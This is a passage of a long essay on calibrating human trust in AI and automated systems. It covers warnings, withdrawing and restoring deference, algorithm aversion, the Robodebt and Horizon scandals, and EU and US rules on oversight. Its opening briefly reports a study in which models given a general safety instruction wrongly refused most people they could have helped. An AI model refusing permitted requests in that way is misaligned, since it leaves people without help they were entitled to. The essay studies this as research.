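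The general instruction would have looked perfectly safe in a test that measured only wrongful acceptance, but with it the models turned away most of the people they could have helped. Giving the models facts about the device reduced these wrongful refusals with little increase in wrongful acceptances. Under a stricter standard that also required the answer to mention the relevant facts, the models did slightly better with some of the documents left out than with all of them included. The researchers wrote the requests and collected only one answer per model for each, so the exact rates may not carry over to other users.

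### Whether users act on the signals

A warning is useful only if it changes what people do. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

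Changing how much people rely on a system doesn't always improve their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people predict, with a program's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the program's confidence led people to follow it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. The cases that were hard for the program were also hard for them, so they had little to contribute when its confidence was low.

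Explanations have a mixed record. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where they didn't protect clinicians from biased advice, some of the AI models had a quite crude flaw, such as diagnosing pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. A heatmap on the chest X-ray gave the 457 clinicians a chance to notice that a model was relying on the wrong features. Their accuracy, compared with working alone, changed as follows:

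| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to judge whether those areas are a sound basis for it.

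Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to follow. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to use it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a more sparing use of explanations, where a system explains the alternatives when its confidence is low and only its top answer when it is high.

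Designers can also force people to stop and think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose an ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard.

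With a 30-second pause on every scan, a doctor who reads 100 scans a day would spend 50 minutes waiting. If the program paused only when its confidence was 75%, as it is for a fifth of the scans in the earlier example, she would wait 10 minutes a day. The pauses would cover 70 of every 116 errors. They would not cover the errors the program makes with high confidence, which are likely to become more common if the hospital changes its scanner.

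### Warnings fitted to the user

A warning that helps a novice may only annoy an expert. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose giving a language model a profile of which subjects its user can judge well, partly or hardly at all. The model adds more warnings and explains its uncertainty more fully in the user's weaker subjects. They worry most about subjects a professional half knows, where she may wrongly believe she can judge an answer. The system therefore compares the profile with what the user asks, in case she has overrated herself.

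In a pilot, four models were given the same questions for two invented users. They warned an expert in language technology on 3% of computing questions and 90% of humanities questions. They warned a literature professor on every computing question and no humanities questions. This shows that models can adjust their warnings to a profile of the user's expertise. Yang and Ma did not test whether the warnings led anyone to check an answer or make a better decision.

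The design also leaves out how reliable the model is. The language expert got a warning on every medical and legal question, so the warnings couldn't help her tell good answers from bad ones. If the model answers 98% of such questions correctly and she would answer 50% correctly, a warning that made her trust her own judgment instead would make her wrong more often. A better design would base warnings on both her profile and the model's measured error rate on each kind of question, and would include advice on what to check or whom to ask.

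## When to withdraw trust, how far and for how long

A user who has noticed a mistake, or received a warning, still has to decide whether to stop following the system. A system that has just made a bad error may be right more often than she is. If she stops using it altogether, she also loses its correct answers.

### Four reasons to stop deferring

Lange offers a rule for this decision. A user should withhold or revisit her deference to a system if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise she should defer:

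- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- **Undermined reliability:** evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In hard cases, it matters whether a user withholds deference or revisits it. Suppose a patient with dark skin uses a program that assesses moles, and its makers tested it only on pale skin, which is a clear domain mismatch. The program may still be right about 75% of moles like his, compared with 55% for the patient on his own, and then ignoring it would make him worse off. He should revisit his deference by seeing a dermatologist. If he can't see one, the program may still be his best guide.

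This condition is hard to apply to language models. Nobody has validated them on most of the questions people ask, so a strict reading would forbid nearly all deference to them. A loose reading encourages what Ibrahim and colleagues call an illusion of universal competence. A law firm that has tested a model on leases for flats has to decide whether a question about a houseboat mooring is of the same kind. Every new case differs from the tested ones in some way, and the condition includes no test for which differences matter.

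A systematic bias can be easier to handle than scattered errors. If a program always overestimates the share of tumour cells by ten percentage points, a pathologist who knows this can subtract ten. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced people's trust more than a large constant one did. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Every imperfect system makes recurring errors, so the user has to ask whether it is making more than its usual error rate predicts.

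When authorities conflict, the user's own opinion can be decisive. If two systems that are each right 90% of the time disagree on a yes/no question, a user who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, can break the tie and be right in 70% of these cases. However, she can nearly always produce a conflict by asking more systems. Suppose the first system is right and she asks nine others that are just as reliable and make independent errors. The chance that at least one disagrees is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If she withdrew her deference whenever any of them disagreed, she would withdraw it in most cases where the first system was right, so she also has to count the systems that agree.

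The condition about novel evidence is too easy to meet, because users nearly always know something the system doesn't. An admissions officer, for example, may know that an applicant was charming at lunch. If a system's answer is 90% likely to be right, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1, so extra evidence should reverse the answer only if it is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. The applicant's charm doesn't meet that standard, though a surgical scar exactly where a program has marked a tumour might.

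### Is this pre-emption with exceptions?

Lange presents the rule as a version of the total evidence view, but defenders of pre-emption already accept most of the rule's exceptions. For Zagzebski, pre-emption depends on the judgment that the source is more likely to be right, and someone who learns that a system is outside its domain or keeps making errors can often no longer make that judgment. Grundmann makes exceptions for evidence the expert lacks and for disagreement among experts, so together the two accounts cover all four conditions.

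Lange's defeaters count against the system's output, while Grundmann's count against the layperson's own reasons. These claims are compatible, because an expert's word could defeat my reasons until something else defeats the expert's word.

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with a program that has read the same image. The program's makers tested it on such images, and nobody else has looked at this one. None of Lange's conditions applies, so under his rule she should defer, as Grundmann would also say. In the 90/70 example, deferring gives her the best answer, but her disagreement has lowered the chance that the program is right from 90% to 79%. Lange's definition of the total evidence view lets her take this into account, but his rule leaves it out, so the rule is closer to restricted pre-emption than the theory behind it is. He could fix this by adding the user's own firm disagreement to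 the reasons for revisiting deference.

### What withdrawal costs

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time inside its domain and 55% outside it. Its user is right 70% of the time everywhere, and 10% of her cases lie outside the domain. If she always follows the system, she is right in 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 86.5% of cases.

Now suppose she tries to spot the outside cases and uses her own judgment on them. She spots a share *d* of them and gains 15 percentage points of accuracy on each, which adds 0.1 × 0.15 × *d*. She also wrongly distrusts a share *f* of the inside cases and loses 20 points on each, which costs 0.9 × 0.20 × *f*. Altogether:

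accuracy = 0.865 + 0.015*d* − 0.18*f*

| What the user does | Outside cases spotted (*d*) | Inside cases wrongly distrusted (*f*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Spots outside cases perfectly | 100% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Is alert, with few false alarms | 80% | 2% | 87.3% |
| Is alert, with more false alarms | 80% | 10% | 85.9% |
| Stops using the system | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |

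Withdrawing trust improves her accuracy only if the share of outside cases she spots (*d*) is more than 12 times the share of inside cases she wrongly distrusts (*f*). Inside cases are nine times as common as outside ones, and she loses 20 points when she withdraws trust on an inside case but gains only 15 on an outside one, so the threshold is 9 × 20/15 = 12. Even if she spots every outside case, she becomes less accurate overall if she wrongly distrusts more than one inside case in 12.

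This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If an error on an outside case is *k* times as bad as one on an inside case, withdrawal helps when *d* exceeds 12*f*/*k*. Where the outside cases include rare cancers and *k* is 12, any warning sign that is better than chance is worth acting on.

People can easily exceed the tolerable rate of false alarms. In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy at West Point and of the general public received advice from an algorithm. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time, even though the analysis covered only rounds where they could confirm the right answer by eye. A user who distrusted 45% of the inside cases in the example would lose 8.1 percentage points and could gain at most 1.5 by spotting outside cases.

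How much she loses by withdrawing trust also depends on what she does instead of following the system. If she can ask a colleague who is right 88% of the time on both kinds of case, accuracy rises 33 points on the outside cases she refers and falls only 2 points on the inside ones. Referring cases then helps whenever *d* is more than about 0.55 times *f*, which nearly any warning sign can achieve. Lee and See describe a study in which errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. This makes sense because drivers who know the streets lose less by ignoring the aid.

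Checking an answer is often less burdensome than rejecting it, but the check can be wrong too. Samani and Atkeson explain that in the block-planning experiment, having GPT-4 check 100 plans stops seven bad ones but wrongly rejects one good one, so it is worthwhile only if stopping the seven is worth more than the expense of the checks plus the value of the lost plan.

### What one error proves

Suppose a hospital has just begun to use a program on a new kind of scan. Its staff think there is a 5% chance that these scans are outside the program's domain, where its error rate is 40% rather than 2%. They then discover that the program has misread one of the new scans.

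Either the scans are outside the domain and the program erred (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020), or they are inside it and the program erred anyway (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019). These are almost equally likely, so the chance that the scans are outside the domain is now 0.020/0.039, or 51%. A second error raises it to about 95%.

| Errors observed | Chance that these scans are outside the domain | Chance that the next answer is right |
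|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 96% |
| 1 | 51% | 79% |
| 2 | 95% | 62% |

The last column matters most for deciding what to do. A doctor who would read 70% of these scans correctly on her own should still follow the program after one error, though she has good reason to start checking its answers. After two errors she should trust her own reading instead.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent once we know whether the scans are inside the domain. If the second error came from scanning the same patient again, the program may have repeated its mistake for the same reason. If that is equally likely inside and outside the domain, the second error adds no evidence and the chance stays at 51%. The calculation also assumes that the staff counted the program's correct readings as well as its errors. If they checked 200 scans and remember only the one that the program got wrong, they have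 ignored 199 pieces of evidence in its favour.

How much the staff can conclude from an error also depends on what they knew before. If they put the chance of a mismatch at 0.5% for a familiar kind of scan, one error raises it to just 9%. An error should therefore change their estimate much more for a kind of case that nobody has tested than for one with a long record.

### One answer, one kind of question, or everything

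In the example with the 90% and 55% success rates, a user who withdraws trust only from outside cases is right 88% of the time, but if she stops trusting the system altogether, she is right only 70% of the time. It is therefore better to withdraw no more trust than the evidence requires.

Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can match a system's competence. Trust is calibrated if its level fits what the system can do. It has good resolution if large differences in competence produce large differences in trust. It is functionally specific if it follows the competence of each part or mode of a system, and temporally specific if it follows changes from moment to moment. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted a good receiver, but their trust had poor temporal specificity because it stayed the same after the receiver lost the satellite signal.

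When people can see a system's parts, they can withdraw trust from one part and still trust the others. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller reduced operators' trust in that controller, but not in similar ones that worked independently. They add that how specific this trust is depends on the operators' goals and the information they receive. A chatbot has no visible parts, so when it gets one question wrong, its users have to work out for themselves which other answers to trust less.

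How far to withdraw trust depends on what the user has found:

| Finding | What to stop trusting |
|---|---|
| An answer contradicts itself, or its citation doesn't support it | That answer |
| Errors are more common than expected on one kind of case | The system's answers on that kind of case |
| Errors appear across unrelated kinds of case, or soon after an update | The whole system, until someone has tested it again |
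| The maker hid or misreported test results | Every claim that rests on the maker's word |

Distrust of a maker can spread to systems that have never made a visible mistake. If a company left failed cases out of one validation report, a hospital should doubt the company's figures for all its programs, but independent tests of those programs are still evidence. An ordinary error by a well-tested program is very weak evidence about whether its maker is honest.

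When a person and an AI system work together, observers also have to decide whom to blame for an error. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's error lowered people's trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI system or the team. The researchers didn't test whether the effect on the technician was larger than the effect on the AI system. If people generally blame the human, they may keep trusting a system even when the human was following its bad advice.

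### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency and reported five experiments on it. In one, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how well 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw this for their own forecasts, some for both and some for neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

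People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate. The same happened in another experiment, in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were about twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Yet as a group, the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the larger human errors didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on a human.

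None of Lange's conditions would have justified rejecting the model. Its developers had built it for this task, and the participants had no information that it lacked. Their disappointment is understandable, though, because the experimenters had told them the model was sophisticated, and its forecasts for the business students were off by an average of 23 percentiles. Participants may have compared it with a perfect forecaster when they should have compared it with their own forecasts, which were off by about 27.

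They also had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. So a company that lets its staff adjust a model's forecasts a little may lose some accuracy on each forecast but gain much more because the staff keep using the model.

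Later experiments suggest that people don't always overreact to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. In ten examples, it failed once, three or five times. Participants then bid to use it themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

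If participants expected the tool to do as well for them as in the examples, it was worth $0.45 to them after one failure and $0.25 after five. Its value fell by 20 cents, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. They bid too little for the good version. They also barely distinguished it from the bad one, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Caution may explain part of the gap, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

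A single error may do little damage to trust, even when the system was confident. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated system had answered each of 60 questions correctly. The questions rested on fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the system's stated confidence. One confidently wrong answer had no statistically clear effect on later bets, but three or more reduced them. Right answers given with low confidence did less harm than confidently wrong ones.

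According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person. Aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field. They may have more reason to trust their own judgment, but they may also have a reputation to protect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that low-skill workers may override a good algorithm because following it would reveal their lack of skill. This can be rational for the worker, but it makes the forecasts worse.

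These results are compatible with the evidence of automation bias. Participants in the admissions experiment learned the true result after every forecast they reviewed, whereas a doctor who reads a scan may not find out for months whether the program was right. People may trust a system too little when they see every error and too much when they see almost none.

### What should restore trust

Trust can take a long time to recover. In a version of the betting experiment, some participants saw five confidently wrong answers early on, after which the system's confidence was a good guide again. After the 40th question, they still bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 for people who had seen no such errors. By then they could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others (90% against 92%), so their low bets cost them money. Some caution was reasonable, however, because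 about a quarter of the answers they saw with a stated confidence of 70% or more were wrong, given how the researchers generated them.

Lee and See suggest another reason why trust may not fully recover. Operators who distrust a pump's automatic controller run the pump themselves, so they can't see how well the controller would have run it and never learn that it has improved. For this reason, Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to send some cases to a distrusted source. That is easy with a program that reads scans, because a hospital can let it read every scan and compare its answers with later results before anyone acts on its answers. A system that steers a car has to be tested in a simulator or on a test track.

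Trust can also return for bad reasons. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. They may have learned to work around its errors, which would justify some of their trust, but familiarity alone doesn't make a robot more reliable. Rumours can have a similar effect. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that a rumour understating the rate of false alarms counteracted this.

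Apologies can also restore trust, at least for a while. In an experiment on building-site tasks described in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot won back trust by apologising after a scripted failure. The apology worked better when the robot was delivering things than when it was gathering information, and participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as failures accumulated, and a broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler attempts at repair. People are right to discount a robot's apology. It is no evidence that the robot will do better next time, because the robot would have apologised whether or not anyone had fixed the fault.

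An explanation can be better evidence because, if it correctly identifies the cause of a failure, the user can work out which other cases to worry about. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people, a robot broke participants' trust, and average trust then recovered to 7.89 with an explanation and 6.21 without one. But the user needs some way to check that the explanation is correct.

Trust should be restored when the system passes a new test on the kind of case where it failed. Suppose the hospital with the two misread scans tries the program on 60 new scans of the same kind, whose diagnoses it already knows, and decides in advance to accept at most four errors. A program with a 2% error rate would pass 99% of the time, one with a 15% error rate would pass only 4% of the time, and one with a 40% error rate would almost never pass. If the program passes, the hospital could go back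 to using it on these scans. It need never have stopped using the program on other scans.

If the maker has changed the program to fix the problem, its past errors and successes may no longer indicate how well it works. The hospital should therefore also retest it on the familiar scans, where the doctors had never stopped trusting it.

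## Authority to advise and authority to decide

A program whose answers are all reliable may still not be entitled to decide what people do about them. Suppose a program estimates that a loan applicant has a 15% chance of failing to repay, and that such estimates are perfectly calibrated. A bank that makes $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each failed one should lend only if the chance of failure is below 10%, because 0.10 × 900 = 0.90 × 100, so it should turn her down. A charity that wants to help people start businesses might value each repaid loan at $225. If it also loses $900 on each failed loan, it breaks even at 20% and should lend to her. The two lenders agree on the facts, and neither could learn from a better estimate how much a new business is worth.

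A program's skill at estimating risk is not enough to justify a lender letting it decide who gets a loan. Doing so would give the program practical authority, the standing to decide what others must do, which needs its own justification.

### Jurisdiction

Raz's independence condition leaves some questions to people themselves, even if an authority would answer them better. A program might predict better than a student which degree would make her happiest, but choosing a degree is part of shaping her own life. Raz concedes that it may be impossible to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for oneself, which would leave it undetermined whether a person is subject to an authority. In such cases the student can treat the prediction as advice, so that she gets most of the benefit of its accuracy and still makes the choice.

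A public body's jurisdiction is the range of matters it has the power to decide. On one reading of administrative law, built on Raz's theory, jurisdiction is the scope of the body's legitimate authority. A decision within that scope replaces a court's own view of what would have been best, while a decision outside it binds nobody, however sensible it is.

In 2006 the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped a corruption investigation into arms contracts with Saudi Arabia after the country threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The High Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully by giving in. The House of Lords reversed the ruling in 2008 because the choice was his to make. One of the judges, Baroness Hale, agreed even though she would have liked to uphold the High Court's decision.

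Raz distinguishes a body's mistakes about the limits of its jurisdiction, which make its decisions void, from its other mistakes, which don't. The distinction is useful because people can often find a mistake about jurisdiction without redoing the body's work. A bank clerk who can't assess a program's estimate of risk can still find out whether the bank authorized the program to refuse loans.

Competence alone can't give someone jurisdiction. A retired detective who judges fraud cases better than the director still has no power to close one. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz similarly objects that Raz's theory fails to rule out the legitimacy of a rational and expert dictator. Raz can reply that a people, like a person, may have good reason to run its own affairs even if a dictator would run them better. But this reply depends heavily on the independence condition, and Raz says little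 about how far that condition extends.

### The argument from better outcomes

Some decisions seem worth handing over. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars could prevent two-thirds of these deaths, keeping human drivers would result in about 27,000 avoidable deaths a year, including many passengers and pedestrians who had no say in who was driving. Someone who insisted on driving himself would be placing much of the risk on other people.

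This is a strong argument for letting AI systems drive cars because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and anyone can count them. Few people need to steer a car to lead a life of their own, and passengers still choose where to go. A government could also withdraw its permission if the cars turned out worse than expected.

The argument is weaker where people disagree about the goal. Suppose an AI system distributes a city's housing budget in the way that most reduces the total nights people spend homeless. Someone who thinks families with children should come first may accept all of its forecasts and still disagree about what the money is for. More accurate forecasts would give her no reason to change her mind.

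It is also harder to withdraw from a decision than from advice. A patient can stop deferring to a chatbot by ignoring it, but someone whose benefits an AI system has cut can be certain that the system is wrong and still not get the money. She needs a person or institution with the power to reverse the decision, and a reason for them to listen to her.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law.

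Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student works for half the year and studies for the other half. While studying she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which the rules reduce by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100:

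| | 13 fortnights working | 13 fortnights studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |

The student has reported her earnings correctly and owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. The tax office's total of $26,000 is also correct. Totals like this could have shown officials that some people's reports didn't match their employers' figures, which was a good reason to ask for payslips. Officials instead treated the average as proof of what people had earned each fortnight and left those people to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

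*Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the commission, explains that income averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

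According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

Many people had noticed the problem long before then. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, had repeatedly rejected income averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and the government didn't appeal to the higher tier, which would have decided the question in public. Officials could therefore keep using the method on everyone else despite these losses.

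*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a later Australian government, accuses the ministers responsible of dismissing or ignoring concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. That government had a political interest in blaming its opponents, but the commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. The officials had a motive to do so, because the scheme was a budget measure and questioning its method meant questioning the savings it was supposed to produce.

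### Horizon

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as independent businesses. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If a branch had less, Horizon reported a shortfall.

A shortfall reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed only that the cash didn't match Horizon's records. The cause could have been theft, a mistake at the counter or a software error. The Post Office treated shortfalls as real losses that subpostmasters had to repay, and often as evidence of a crime.

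Horizon could have been right about nearly every branch and still been poor evidence of theft. Suppose that in a year, 10 out of 10,000 subpostmasters steal from their branches, while software errors create false shortfalls in 0.5% of branches. Horizon then reports 10 shortfalls due to theft and 50 due to its own errors. If the Post Office prosecuted everyone with a shortfall, five out of six defendants would be innocent, even though Horizon was right about 99.5% of branches.

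About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that there was a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. It also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty, but that they maintained it was accurate. The inquiry's chair, Williams, speaks of "misplaced reliance" on Horizon in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*.

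Subpostmasters were the first to notice the computer errors. They knew whether they had taken any money, but a thief would also have denied it, so a single denial was weak evidence. Hundreds of similar denials from people with no history of dishonesty would have been much stronger. The Post Office was best placed to put them together, but many subpostmasters have testified that its staff told them nobody else was having problems. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and most of that evidence was in records the subpostmasters couldn't see.

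Alan Bates and more than 500 others brought a case in which a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office (2025) has since admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". The official account of who knew what is still incomplete. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes of his report were some months from completion and that he was still sending warning letters to people he intended to criticise.

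Neither Robodebt nor Horizon used advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software. A more accurate system would harm fewer people, but those it did harm might find it even harder to get a hearing, because officials would have better reason to assume that any complaint was mistaken.

### When a score is a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

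A company might try to avoid this rule by buying a score from another company and having its own staff make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decisions.

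The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could but wouldn't have to. Calling a score advice therefore doesn't stop it from counting as a decision if the lender relies on it strongly, although the court didn't specify how strongly.

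A loan officer who can't tell when a score is wrong may do best by always following it, like the user in the 90/70 example. This ruling means that the score then probably counts as a decision under Article 22, even though her deference is rational. But the law doesn't require her to guess when to depart from the score. Where an exception allows automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the result, give their side of the story and ask for a person to intervene. The applicant may then supply facts that the system never had, such as that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which can give the loan officer a good reason to depart from the score.

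The ruling still stood in 2026. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

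The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, nobody is legally required to comply with Article 14. Even after those dates, providers won't have to meet the new requirements for any model of system that was already on the market, unless they significantly change its design.

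The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or Horizon even if it had been in force. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and both systems seem to have worked that way. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

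### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some software as medical devices. By law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals isn't a device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Software that is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment is a device. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation, and the agency warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary records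 may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. Software that analyses medical images is always a device, even when the radiologist has time to review its output.

Calling software a medical device lets the FDA require evidence that it is safe and effective, but doesn't ban it. It seems sound to give the agency more power over a product when its users are less able to check it. But a doctor who has time to review a recommendation may still not do so. The FDA recommends that software flag missing or unexpected data in a patient's record, which would help her notice when she has information the program lacks.

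The FDA relaxed its position slightly in 2026. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington doesn't consider the revision a fundamental shift towards deregulation, since many existing policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). A single recommendation may still be harder to question than a list, because the doctor has to think of the alternatives herself.

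### What one overseer can do

These rules assume that a person with the right information and the power to act on it can catch a system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether Article 14 will achieve this. They fear that providers will treat it merely as a duty to tell overseers that automation bias exists. People who know about the bias can still be subject to it, as suggested by the physicians who followed planted errors in AI output even after a 20-hour course on AI.

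Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that Article 14 should not make providers alone responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but not to make them aware of the bias.

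Workload alone can make oversight meaningless. An official who has to approve 200 benefit debts in a 7.5-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. She can't contact an employer or find old payslips in that time, so she can only compare the system's figure with other figures on the same screen. In the student's case, everything on the screen might be consistent with a debt of $5,850.

The rule is also hard to enforce. To prove automation bias, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions. A single wrong approval is not enough to prove bias. Providers could also protect themselves by displaying so many doubts that overseers reject good advice. That may keep people in charge, but it would harm people such as a qualified applicant whom the system accepted and the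 overseer turned down.

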